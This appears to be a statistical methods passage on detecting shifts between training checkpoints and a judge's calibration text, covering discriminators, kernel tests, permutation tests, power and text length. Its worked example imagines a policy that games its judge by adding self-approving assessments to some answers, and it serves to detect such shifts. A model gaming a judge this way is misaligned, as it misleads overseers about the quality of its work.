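The comparison most like two checkpoints is between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, because the instruct version was trained from the base version. The classifier separated them with 96.8% accuracy. But the instruct version had gone through all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, while two checkpoints of one run may be only a few hundred updates apart. The classifier's accuracy on two checkpoints could therefore be much lower, perhaps close to its accuracy on the decoding comparisons.

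Models trained from the same base can still produce different output, though. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one base model, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, and could then tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Gemma families on the same dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. The fine-tuning text had a greater effect than the starting model. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of example answers, so how fast its checkpoints diverge will depend on what the judge rewards.

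Even very small differences in training can make models' outputs distinguishable. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on identical data. They then trained two classifiers, a logistic regression on single-token counts and a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder, to identify which of three models had written a text. Chance accuracy was 33.3%.

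| What differed between the three models | Token counts | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The discriminator using token counts did almost as well as the encoder when the models differed only in seed, but ten points worse when they differed in learning rate. A developer cannot know beforehand which kind of change a policy has undergone, which is a reason to try both discriminators. However, these models were trained separately from scratch, so the results may not carry over to two checkpoints of one run, which share most of their history.

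*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on checkpoints, although it used a kernel test instead of a classifier. The study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate and compared its saved checkpoints with the original model. Each model continued passages from Wikipedia, with at most 50 tokens per answer. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code, which has little to do with the Wikipedia task. The fine-tuning was supervised, meaning that the model learned to imitate example texts. It is an open question whether reinforcement learning would produce a detectable change as quickly, but the result makes it likely that checkpoints hundreds of steps apart differ detectably.

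A classifier can miss other small changes even with plenty of data. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested whether Sun and colleagues' classifier could distinguish four language models from their quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits. With 10,000 training texts per version, the classifier was ineffective. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't rule out a real difference between the models, although a difference this small may not affect the judge.

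### Training texts against test texts

If a discriminator has no real ability, its accuracy on n test texts varies around 50% with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The strength of the evidence is the number of standard errors by which accuracy exceeds one half:

z = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × √n.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier can find subtler patterns and raise accuracy, but it needs more training texts, which lowers n, the number of texts left for the test.

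Suppose the developer has 4,000 texts. A logistic regression on a few counts trains on 400 of them and classifies 54% of the remaining 3,600 correctly, so z is 4.8. A fine-tuned encoder trains on 3,000 and classifies 57% of the remaining 1,000 correctly, so z is 4.4. The encoder's accuracy is higher, but its evidence against the null hypothesis is slightly weaker because it has fewer test texts. It would need an accuracy of about 57.6% on those 1,000 texts to reach a z of 4.8.

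*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) describes the same conflict as a trade-off between bias and variance. A large training set brings the classifier's true error close to the lowest possible error, while a large test set brings the measured error close to the true one. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) measured the effect of splitting on a classifier-based test that normally trains and evaluates on the same data. Setting aside half of the new data for evaluation made the test less sensitive in every case. *LOTTERY* (2026) explains why splitting does the most harm when samples are very small. The classifier learns mainly noise from its few training texts, and the few texts left for testing give an unstable result.

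The benefit of adding training texts depends on how similar the sources are. With 10 training samples, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified four instruct models with 40.3% accuracy, against 25% by chance, and accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 samples. Suzuki and colleagues found no plateau when they classified text from six pretrained models. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size, from 1,000 to a million texts per model. At a million, the encoder reached 85.0% and the classifier using token counts reached 49.2%, against 16.7% by chance. Distinguishing close checkpoints is probably more like this harder six-model task, so a developer should not assume that a discriminator has stopped improving at 10,000 texts.

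Calibration text is expensive because humans must label it. If the early checkpoint still exists, the developer can keep all of that text for testing and train the discriminator on thousands of new answers, generated inexpensively from the early and current checkpoints. The training answers should respond to different prompts from the test answers. A discriminator trained this way is less likely to learn quirks in how the developer selected or stored the calibration text, so it is better suited to detecting a change in the policy than to detecting those quirks.

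Without the early checkpoint, cross-validation makes better use of a small collection. The developer divides the prompts into five groups, trains a discriminator on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every group has been the test set. Every text then counts towards the accuracy, and no discriminator classifies a text it was trained on. The five discriminators share training texts, so their results are not independent and the simple standard error above is no longer exact.

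The developer should also choose between candidates without using the test part. Trying six discriminators on the test part and reporting the best accuracy raises the false-alarm rate, because one of them may do well by luck. A safe procedure is to compare the candidates by cross-validation within the training part, retrain the best one on all of it, and run the test once.

### Kernel tests and nearest-neighbour tests

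A kernel is a function that measures how similar two texts are. A kernel test asks whether texts from the same source resemble each other more than texts from different sources do. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q.

Gao and colleagues obtained their best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If two answers from the same model match at 12 positions on average and answers from different models match at 10, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. The test needs no training, so the developer can use every text for testing. With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from each model, its median power was 77.4% across a range of changes, including quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text).

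This kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it cannot detect a change in word combinations that leaves those frequencies the same. Suppose the early checkpoint answers "very good" or "not bad" equally often, and the later one answers "very bad" or "not good" equally often. Each word appears at each position as often under one checkpoint as under the other, so the discrepancy is zero, although a discriminator that uses word pairs would make no mistakes.

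The test also compares only answers to the same prompt. In the running example, each of the 2,000 prompts has one answer per source, so there are no pairs for computing similarity within a source. The developer would have to draw several new answers per prompt from both checkpoints, or use a kernel that compares answers to different prompts, which adds variation in topic. The repeated answers may explain why the test can detect changes that a classifier misses. Gao and colleagues detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B every time with 250 answers per model, while *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found a classifier ineffective on a similar comparison. The experiments also differed in temperature and prompts, so their results only suggest this explanation.

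Kernel tests can fail too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared an MMD test with two others, including its own rank-based method, and none of the three reliably detected the 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model.

A nearest-neighbour test starts from embeddings. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples, finds the nearest neighbour of each text in the reference sample, and counts how many of those neighbours also belong to the reference sample. With the calibration text as the reference and 2,000 texts in each sample, about 1,000 of the neighbours should be calibration texts if both samples come from the same source. A much higher count suggests that the calibration text forms clusters of its own.

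Which test has the most power depends on the kind of shift. In simulations with 250 points per sample, the MMD test and a classical test of means had the most power when the distribution's mean shifted, while ASK-NN had the most when only the spread changed. A policy whose answers become more alike without changing on average would resemble a change in spread. ASK-NN also ran faster than MMD and needed less memory at large sample sizes. On real text embeddings, the formula for ASK-NN's p-value did not control false alarms properly. Zakharov and colleagues corrected this by shuffling the source labels and recomputing the statistic, so a developer should do the same.

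*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) compared tests of whether two variables are related. Two-sample testing is a case of this problem in which one variable is the text and the other is its source. Methods that did not split the data beat some of those that did on small datasets but did worse than them on large ones. This suggests that a kernel or nearest-neighbour test is attractive when texts are scarce, when the developer can sample each prompt many times, or as a quick check before training anything. A discriminator seems preferable with larger samples of long, varied answers, especially if the developer wants to see which texts distinguish the later checkpoint.

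### Recommended defaults

These defaults are recommendations based on the evidence above, but no study has compared them on a judge's calibration text. The sample sizes are per source, with one answer per prompt.

With 200 texts from each checkpoint, logistic regression on frozen embeddings plus a few counts of length and formatting is a suitable discriminator. Five-fold cross-validation by prompt lets all 400 texts contribute to the accuracy, but the standard error of that accuracy is still about 2.5 percentage points, so the test will miss small shifts. If the early checkpoint still exists, it is better to fine-tune an encoder on several thousand fresh answers from each checkpoint and test it on the original 400 texts. A nearest-neighbour test that computes its p-value by shuffling the labels is a reasonable alternative, provided the developer chooses it before looking at any results.

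With 2,000 texts, as in the running example, divide the prompts equally between training and testing. Within the training part, compare a fine-tuned encoder of about RoBERTa's size with a logistic regression on n-grams, then run the better one on the 2,000 test texts. The n-gram model is worth keeping even if it does worse, because its weights can help explain a detection.

With 20,000 texts from each source, a good choice is to keep the equal split and fine-tune an encoder built from a large language model, using LoRA to limit compute. The split leaves 10,000 training texts per source, the number at which Sun and colleagues' results levelled off. The 20,000 test texts across both sources give a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so an accuracy of 51% would be nearly three standard errors above chance.

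## From held-out accuracy to a p-value and a sample size

### The null distribution

Take n held-out texts, each equally likely to come from either source. If the sources have the same distribution, each of the discriminator's guesses amounts to a coin toss. If the texts are also independent of one another, the number of correct guesses C has a binomial distribution:

P(C = c) = (n choose c) / 2ⁿ.

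Under the null hypothesis, the number of correct predictions on n held-out examples, C, has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. Accuracy, C/n, therefore has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). For large n the distribution is approximately normal, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab use this approximation to compute p-values.

A discriminator that classifies 218 of 400 held-out texts correctly has an accuracy of 54.5%. Under the null hypothesis, the number of correct guesses has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. Because the count is a whole number, the normal approximation works best when measured from 217.5, which is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The p-value is about 0.04, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis. The minimum count for rejection is 217. The test is one-sided because accuracy well below 50% usually indicates a fault, such as splitting matched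 prompts across the training and test parts.

With few texts, the possible p-values are far apart. For 40 texts, 26 correct guesses give p = 0.040 and 25 give p = 0.077, so a test at the 5% level raises false alarms only 4% of the time. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) argue in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* that these gaps are one reason accuracy tests miss real differences in small samples.

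### Accuracy and total variation distance

Let S be the set of texts that the discriminator assigns to the policy sample. It is right about a policy text that falls in S and about a calibration text that falls outside it. On balanced samples, its expected accuracy is

½ Q(S) + ½ [1 − P(S)] = ½ + ½ [Q(S) − P(S)].

The largest possible value of Q(S) − P(S) is the total variation distance, TV, which is why the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. A real discriminator may use a worse set, so its expected accuracy gives only a lower bound:

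TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

This bound applies to the discriminator's accuracy over all the texts the two sources could produce, which 400 texts only estimate. Entering 54.5% into the formula gives 0.09, but that figure is not a safe lower bound. Even with identical sources, a test on 400 texts gives an accuracy above 50% almost half the time. The developer should first compute a lower confidence bound for the accuracy. At 95% confidence it is

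0.545 − 1.645 × √(0.545 × 0.455 / 400) ≈ 0.504,

so the data support only the claim that TV is at least about 0.01. In the running example, where a discriminator that uses length gets about 1,600 of 2,000 texts right, the same calculation gives 0.785 for accuracy and 0.57 for TV. That is close to the 0.6 that the length difference alone implies.

### Power and the number of held-out texts

Write the discriminator's true accuracy as ½ + ε. At significance level α, the test rejects when the measured accuracy exceeds ½ + z/(2√n), where z is the matching normal cut-off (1.645 for 5%). The measured accuracy varies around ½ + ε with standard deviation √((¼ − ε²)/n). The chance that it exceeds the cut-off is the formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab give for power:

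power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If the true accuracy in the 400-text example is 54.5%, the power is 56%. A developer who repeated the test with new texts from the same two sources would fail to reject the null hypothesis 44% of the time. To choose a sample size, the developer can solve the formula for n. The table gives approximate totals across both sources for a test at the 5% level.

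| True accuracy | Lower bound on TV | Held-out texts for 80% power | Held-out texts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 | 21,400 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 3,860 | 5,350 |
| 53% | 0.06 | 1,715 | 2,375 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 616 | 853 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 153 | 210 |

Halving the discriminator's advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of test texts needed for the same power. The 2,000 test texts in the running example give 80% power when the true accuracy is about 52.8%. Detecting an accuracy of 51% with the same power would require about 7,750 calibration texts in the test part alone, nearly four times as many as the developer has labelled.

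The accuracy in this table is that of the discriminator the developer actually trains. If two sources have a TV of 0.10, a discriminator can reach at most 55% accuracy, but one that has learned only part of the difference may reach 52%, and the test then needs 3,860 texts instead of 616. The developer can roughly estimate the accuracy beforehand by cross-validating within the training part or by running the procedure on an earlier pair of checkpoints.

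Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove, in the 2021 journal version of "Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing", that power approaches 100% as the samples grow for any classifier whose true accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount. They also show that power is highest when half the data goes to training, in the special case of a linear classifier and equal-sized samples from two normal distributions with the same known covariance. They leave open whether this holds when the covariance must be estimated, so an equal split is a reasonable convention for a fine-tuned encoder but has not been proven optimal.

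### Unequal sample sizes

A developer can easily generate policy outputs but has a limited supply of calibration text, so the samples may differ in size. If the test part has 300 calibration texts and 100 policy texts, a discriminator that labels every text "calibration" is 75% accurate. Averaging the separate accuracies for the two sources corrects for this. Chance is then 50% regardless of sample size, because the same discriminator scores 100% on calibration texts and 0% on policy texts.

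Let a₀ and a₁ be the accuracies on n₀ calibration texts and n₁ policy texts. The test statistic that Kim, Ramdas and colleagues analyse is equivalent to

z = (a₀ + a₁ − 1) / √( a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀ + a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ ).

Suppose the discriminator correctly classifies 216 of the 300 calibration texts (72%) and 40 of the 100 policy texts (40%). Its overall accuracy is 64%, worse than the 75% it would get by always guessing "calibration". The average of the two class accuracies is 56%, which gives a z of about 2.2 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.015.

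Extra policy texts can improve the test only by a limited amount. When the discriminator predicts each source about equally often, the test is about as precise as a balanced one with 4n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁) texts in total. With 1,000 calibration texts, raising the number of policy texts from 1,000 to 9,000 increases that total from 2,000 to 3,600, and no number of policy texts can raise it above 4,000. The developer should also give the two sources equal total weight during training, or the discriminator will learn to favour the larger one.

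### Permutation tests

A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data instead of assuming coin tosses. The analyst shuffles the source labels many times, recomputes the accuracy after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as high as the real one. With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high) / (1 + B).

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues describe two permutation tests. The half-permutation test keeps the trained discriminator and shuffles only the labels of the held-out texts. The full-permutation test shuffles all the labels and trains a new discriminator after each shuffle. Both keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size, provided the texts are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. The normal approximation guarantees this only in the limit of large samples.

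Ramdas and two co-authors preferred full permutation in the 2016 draft of the paper. Shuffling only the test labels tests whether one particular discriminator beats chance, while retraining after each shuffle tests whether any discriminator trained this way could. The journal version adds that full permutation may have more power because the shuffled accuracies can take more values. But if fine-tuning an encoder takes an hour, full permutation with 1,000 shuffles takes about six weeks, whereas shuffling the test labels 1,000 times takes seconds.

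For plain accuracy, the half-permutation test needs no shuffling because it is the same as Fisher's exact test on a two-by-two table of true sources and guesses. If the 400 test texts contain 200 from each source and the discriminator guesses each source 200 times, 218 correct guesses give p = 0.045. This is slightly larger than the binomial p-value because, with the source and guess totals fixed, the number of correct guesses can change only in steps of two.

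When a discriminator assigns far more texts to one source than to the other, a binomial test can miss most of the evidence. Suppose the later checkpoint adds a self-approving assessment to 5% of its answers and the early checkpoint never does. Among 1,000 test texts from each source, the discriminator assigns exactly those 50 texts to the policy sample and the other 1,950 to the calibration text. It is right on 1,050 of the 2,000 texts, or 52.5%, which gives a binomial p-value of 0.013. But all 50 texts it assigned to the policy sample came from there. Under the null hypothesis, each had an even chance of coming from either source, so the probability of this result is below 1 in 10¹⁴, which is the p-value from Fisher's test. The binomial test treats the other 1,950 guesses as independent coin tosses, but they are all the same guess, and about half of them had to be right.

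Shuffling the labels does not fix a test that measures accuracy on the training texts. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that a classifier with enough features can fit its training data almost perfectly, and can fit shuffled labels just as well. The real and shuffled accuracies are then all near 100%, so the test has almost no power. A fine-tuned encoder can easily memorise a few thousand texts, so it needs held-out texts even when the analyst uses permutations.

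### Several responses per prompt

Drawing several responses per prompt yields more texts, but the discriminator's guesses about responses to one prompt tend to agree. Let each prompt in the test part have k responses, and let ρ be the average correlation between two of its guesses being correct. Each guess contributes a variance of ¼ to the prompt's number of correct guesses. Each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρ/4. The total is

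k/4 + k(k − 1)ρ/4 = (k/4) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The binomial formula gives k/4, so the true variance of the accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the binomial value. Whether this factor is above or below 1 depends on how the developer assigned prompts to sources.

Let q(x) be the probability that the discriminator guesses "policy sample" for a response to prompt x. Under the null hypothesis, both checkpoints answer x the same way, so q(x) is the same for both. Let D be the average of (q(x) − ½)² over the prompts. D measures how much the guess depends on the prompt, and it can be large even if the discriminator never trained on these prompts. For instance, a discriminator might associate legal questions with the policy sample for no good reason.

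If all k responses to a prompt come from the same source, the classifier's guesses about them tend to be right or wrong together. Each guess is right with probability q(x) if the source is the policy sample and 1 − q(x) if it is the calibration text. In both cases the covariance between two guesses averages D. Dividing by the variance of ¼ gives ρ = 4D, which is never negative. The binomial test therefore understates the variance and raises too many false alarms.

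With matched prompts, half of the k responses come from each source. Two responses from the same source still have covariance D. Two from different sources have covariance −D, because a tendency to guess "policy sample" for this prompt makes one guess right and the other wrong. Each response has k/2 − 1 partners from its own source and k/2 from the other, so its covariances sum to −D. The average correlation is ρ = −4D/(k − 1), and the variance factor becomes 1 − 4D. Since this is at most 1, the binomial test is conservative.

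Suppose q(x) is 0.8 for half the prompts and 0.2 for the other half, so D = 0.09. The table shows the effect on a nominal 5% test with 400 texts.

| Design | Variance factor | Standard error of accuracy | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts, two responses from each source | 0.64 | 2.0 points | 2% |
| One response per prompt, different prompts for each source | 1 | 2.5 points | 5% |
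| Four responses per prompt, all from one source | 2.08 | 3.6 points | 13% |

In the last design, the 400 texts have an effective sample size of only 400/2.08 ≈ 192. Drawing more responses to the same 100 prompts cannot raise that number above about 278, so a developer who needs more power should add prompts.

The matched result also requires the responses to be independent once the prompt is fixed. If the developer enters several turns of one conversation as separate items, responses from the same source resemble one another for reasons other than the prompt, and the test may raise too many false alarms.

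The usual correction treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. The developer computes the accuracy for each prompt and estimates the standard error from the spread of those accuracies. In a permutation test, the shuffling must match how prompts were assigned to sources. If both sources responded to the same prompts, the developer shuffles source labels only among responses to the same prompt. If each prompt belongs to one source, the developer shuffles labels between prompts, so that all responses to a prompt share a label.

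The test is particularly simple when prompts are matched, with one response from each source. Suppose 200 prompts produce 400 texts, and the discriminator gets both responses right for 45 prompts, both wrong for 27 and exactly one right for 128, again making 218 correct guesses. For the 128 prompts, it made the same guess about both responses, so exactly one had to be right, and these prompts provide no evidence of a difference. Of the remaining 72 prompts, it got 45 right, where chance predicts 36. The p-value is about 0.02, half the binomial value of 0.04.

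### The power that accuracy loses

Accuracy depends only on whether each predicted probability is above or below 0.5. A correct guess made at 51% counts as much as one made at 99%, so the test does not use the discriminator's confidence.

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues calculate exactly how much power a test loses by relying on classifier accuracy when two normal distributions have the same covariance but different means, with about as many dimensions as data points. They use Hotelling's T² test as the benchmark because it compares the two mean vectors directly and has the best possible power in this setting when the covariance is known. They prove that a test based on the accuracy of a linear classifier needs at least √π ≈ 1.77 times as much data to reach the same power. For classifiers that must estimate the variances, the loss is the same relative to the corresponding variants of Hotelling's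 test, and it is smaller for distributions with heavier tails.

The 1.77 is the product of two factors. Training on half the data and testing on the other half contributes √2 ≈ 1.41, and counting correct guesses instead of averaging the classifier's scores contributes 1.25. Rosenblatt and colleagues had derived a much larger factor, at least 6.3, from the 2016 draft, but the 2021 proof supersedes it. In their simulations, with 40 data points in 23 dimensions, tests that compared means directly still had more power than tests based on accuracy.

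These results favour a direct test only when the analyst knows what kind of difference to expect. A developer comparing checkpoints rarely knows this, and the average of a set of raw texts has no obvious meaning. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues themselves recommend a flexible classifier when the data are highly structured or abundant and the analyst cannot specify the difference in advance. These conditions fit policy outputs well. The developer can still avoid part of the loss of power by keeping the discriminator and replacing accuracy with a statistic that uses its scores.

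### Statistics that use the discriminator's scores

The AUC is the chance that a random policy text scores above a random calibration text, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the discriminator ranks the texts. If the texts are independent, its standard error under the null hypothesis is √((n₀ + n₁ + 1)/(12n₀n₁)), as in the rank-sum test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) bases its test on this statistic.

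Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the mean logit of the policy texts minus the mean logit of the calibration texts as their test statistic. The logit is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the discriminator's estimated probability that a text came from the policy sample. If p is accurate and the samples are the same size, a text's logit equals log(Q(t)/P(t)), where Q(t) and P(t) are the text's probabilities under the current policy and the calibration source. The statistic then estimates the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance measure that gives great weight to texts much likelier under one source than the other. To set the rejection threshold, Cheng and Cloninger shuffle the test labels without retraining the network. Their test had more power than accuracy-based network tests on synthetic data and on images of handwritten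 digits.

Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, give a theoretical reason for using such scores. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when both distributions are known, no test at a given significance level has more power than one based on the ratio of their probabilities. Bayes' theorem turns a classifier's probabilities into an estimate of that ratio:

Q(t)/P(t) = [p(t)/(1 − p(t))] × (n₀/n₁).

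Their main statistic is the average logarithm of this ratio over one of the samples. They prove that the test approaches the best possible power if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones uniformly over all inputs, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial". In simulations with 100 points per sample in 100 dimensions, their tests had more power than accuracy tests using the same classifiers. They also propose using the variance of the estimated probabilities, which should be near zero when the sources are the same.

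*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) describes a regression-based test that uses a linear classifier and matches the power of Hotelling's test for small differences in large samples. It therefore avoids the loss of power that comes from counting correct guesses. In the paper's simulations, two accuracy tests built on the same kind of classifier had less power.

The self-approving assessments show how much the choice can matter. In the earlier example, the discriminator assigned every ordinary answer to the calibration text. A more realistic discriminator would give ordinary answers probabilities close to one half, some above and some below, so its guesses about them would be nearly random. Suppose it still gives a probability of 0.95 to each of the 50 answers with an assessment. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 test texts from each source.

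| Statistic | Expected value | Value under the null | Standard errors above the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.25% | 50% | 1.1 |
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean logit difference | 0.147 | 0 | About 7 |

Accuracy would usually miss the change, because the noise from 1,950 arbitrary guesses hides the 50 informative ones. The AUC does better because those 50 answers rank above every calibration text, but it ignores how far above, which the mean logit difference takes into account. A policy that has learned a new way to get high scores from the judge may at first use it in only a few answers, so the logit statistic is a better choice than accuracy for detecting this.

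The advantage is smaller when the shift affects all texts slightly. If the discriminator is fixed and the scores from both sources are normally distributed with equal spread and slightly different means, the AUC needs about 1.05 times as many test texts as the mean difference, and accuracy needs about 1.57 times as many. The 1.57 is larger than the factor of 1.25 above because in that case the extra data also improved the classifier.

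An overconfident network can distort the mean logit by giving a single odd text a logit of 30, which counts about as much as ten texts at a probability of 0.95. A developer can limit the logits to a range such as −5 to 5, provided they choose the range before running the test. The AUC is safer when the probabilities are unreliable, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Accuracy still gives the most convenient bound on total variation distance (TV). At any cut-off, the share of policy texts that score above it exceeds the share of calibration texts by at most TV, so the AUC cannot exceed ½ + TV. A true AUC of 0.545 therefore guarantees only that TV is at least 0.045, while a true accuracy of 54.5% guarantees at least 0.09. The AUC of the best possible discriminator is at least (1 + TV)/2. Chen and Lei quote both limits, but their total variation distance is twice the TV used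 here. It is reasonable to take the p-value from a score-based statistic and the bound on TV from accuracy.

### Cross-fitting

A single split leaves half the calibration text out of the test. In *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022) compared tests on samples from an astronomical catalogue. Two tests that used the full sample, one of them their own, missed fewer real differences than two classifier tests that split it. They suggest splitting as a possible reason, although the tests also differed in other ways.

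With cross-fitting, the developer rotates through the folds as in cross-validation, so every text counts towards the statistic. The binomial distribution no longer gives an exact p-value, because each text also helps to train the discriminators that score texts in the other folds.

Chen and Lei work out when a normal approximation is still valid. They apply it to checking whether a classifier's predicted labels match real ones. Their null hypothesis allows a small difference between the distributions, and this tolerance also matters when setting an alarm level. The main requirement is that the trained discriminator be stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training item hardly changes it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights usually meets this requirement. Fine-tuned encoders may not, especially when trained on a few hundred texts, where even a new random seed can change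 many predictions.

If stability is doubtful, the developer can use full permutation, which repeats the entire cross-fitting procedure after each shuffle. With 200 texts per source and logistic regression on frozen embeddings, 1,000 shuffles of five folds mean 5,000 small models, which an ordinary computer can train in minutes. The developer should compute the AUC within each fold and average the results, because scores from different discriminators may not be on the same scale. For small samples, Rosenblatt and colleagues instead recommend the leave-one-out bootstrap, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and tests each on the items its resample left out.

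As with the discriminator, the developer should choose the statistic before seeing the test results. To use accuracy, AUC and mean logit difference together, the developer can divide the significance level equally among them and reject only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017.

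## Power on long text

The sample sizes in the previous section are numbers of texts, regardless of length. But a policy's patterns recur within an answer, so a 2,000-token answer usually contains more evidence of its source than a 100-token one. The amount of extra evidence depends on whether the change runs through the whole answer or appears in one place, and on how the discriminator processes long inputs.

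### How small differences add up

Suppose a marker phrase such as "it is worth noting" appears on average once per 1,000 tokens in the calibration text and twice per 1,000 in the policy sample. If occurrences are independent, the number of them in a text, k, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

For a text of n tokens, the mean λ is n/1,000 for calibration text and 2n/1,000 for the policy sample. A count of k is therefore 2ᵏ × e^(−n/1,000) times as likely under the policy as under the calibration text. The best rule is to guess "policy sample" when this ratio is above 1, which happens when k exceeds n/693.

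At 2,000 tokens, the rule labels a text as policy output if it has three or more occurrences. It correctly classifies about 76% of policy texts and 68% of calibration texts, for an accuracy of 72%. The last column below gives the approximate number of held-out texts needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Tokens per text | Mean count, calibration and policy | Guess "policy sample" at | Best accuracy from the count | Held-out texts needed |
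|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1 or more | 54% | 830 |
| 500 | 0.5 and 1 | 1 or more | 62% | 106 |
| 2,000 | 2 and 4 | 3 or more | 72% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 15 or more | 91% | Under 10 |

The gap between the mean counts grows in proportion to the text length n, while the random variation in each count grows only with √n. Quadrupling the length therefore doubles the gap relative to the random variation. While accuracy is still close to one half, this roughly doubles its advantage over chance, so the test needs about a quarter as many texts. The total amount of text needed falls much less, from about 83,000 tokens with 100-token texts to about 60,000 with 2,000-token texts.

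A discriminator can combine many such habits. The logarithm of the probability ratio for a whole response is a sum with one term per token:

log [Q(y | x) / P(y | x)] = Σ log [Q(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

Most terms are close to zero, but they accumulate. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) applies a classical result to this sum. If the false-alarm rate is fixed and tokens are independent, the lowest possible miss rate falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, the average of log(P/Q) over calibration text. In the marker example D is only about 0.0003, but once texts are long, each additional 7,500 tokens still cuts this miss rate about tenfold.

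### Dependence between tokens

Tokens in real text depend on the ones before them. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) allows this dependence to extend over the entire preceding text. Its test compares the average surprise per token that a known model assigns to a text with the value expected if that model wrote the text. The paper expresses the gap between the two as an average of martingale differences, terms whose expected value is zero given everything that came before, and uses this to prove that the probabilities of false alarms and misses both fall exponentially with length. It also shows that for some pairs of models, no test can make these probabilities fall faster than exponentially.

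Dependence does make each token worth less. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the length at which a detector reaches a chosen power, if its score is an average over tokens:

n* = (1/r) × [(z_α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean scores per token for the two sources, σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations, z_α and z_β are the normal cut-offs for the false-alarm and miss rates, and r is the ratio of effective to actual tokens. In their simulation, the means differed by a quarter of a standard deviation and r was 0.54. The formula gives 298 tokens for detecting 80% of machine texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the simulated detector reached 80% at 300 tokens. If the tokens had been independent, 161 would have been enough.

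A single discount of this kind works when dependence fades over a few sentences, but fails if a habit persists through a whole answer. Suppose half the texts from each source never use the marker phrase, perhaps because the prompt asks for code, and the other half use it twice as often as before. The averages are still one and two per 1,000 tokens. But at 10,000 tokens the best accuracy is about 73% instead of 91%. Longer texts can't raise it above 75%, because half the texts contain no evidence, so the developer needs more texts to learn more.

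### The dispute over detectability

Researchers have argued about length and detection mainly in connection with telling machine text from human text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on any detector:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts with 1% false alarms requires a distance of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better models to imitate people more closely, which would shrink the distance and make detection harder. To test this, they sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and estimated the distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The larger models were closer to web text at every sequence length they tried. Replacing tokens with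 five groups discards almost all the information in a text, so these estimates are a poor guide to the true distances.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector may have more than one text to go on. For n independent texts from the same unknown source, the distance between the two joint distributions is

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n)),

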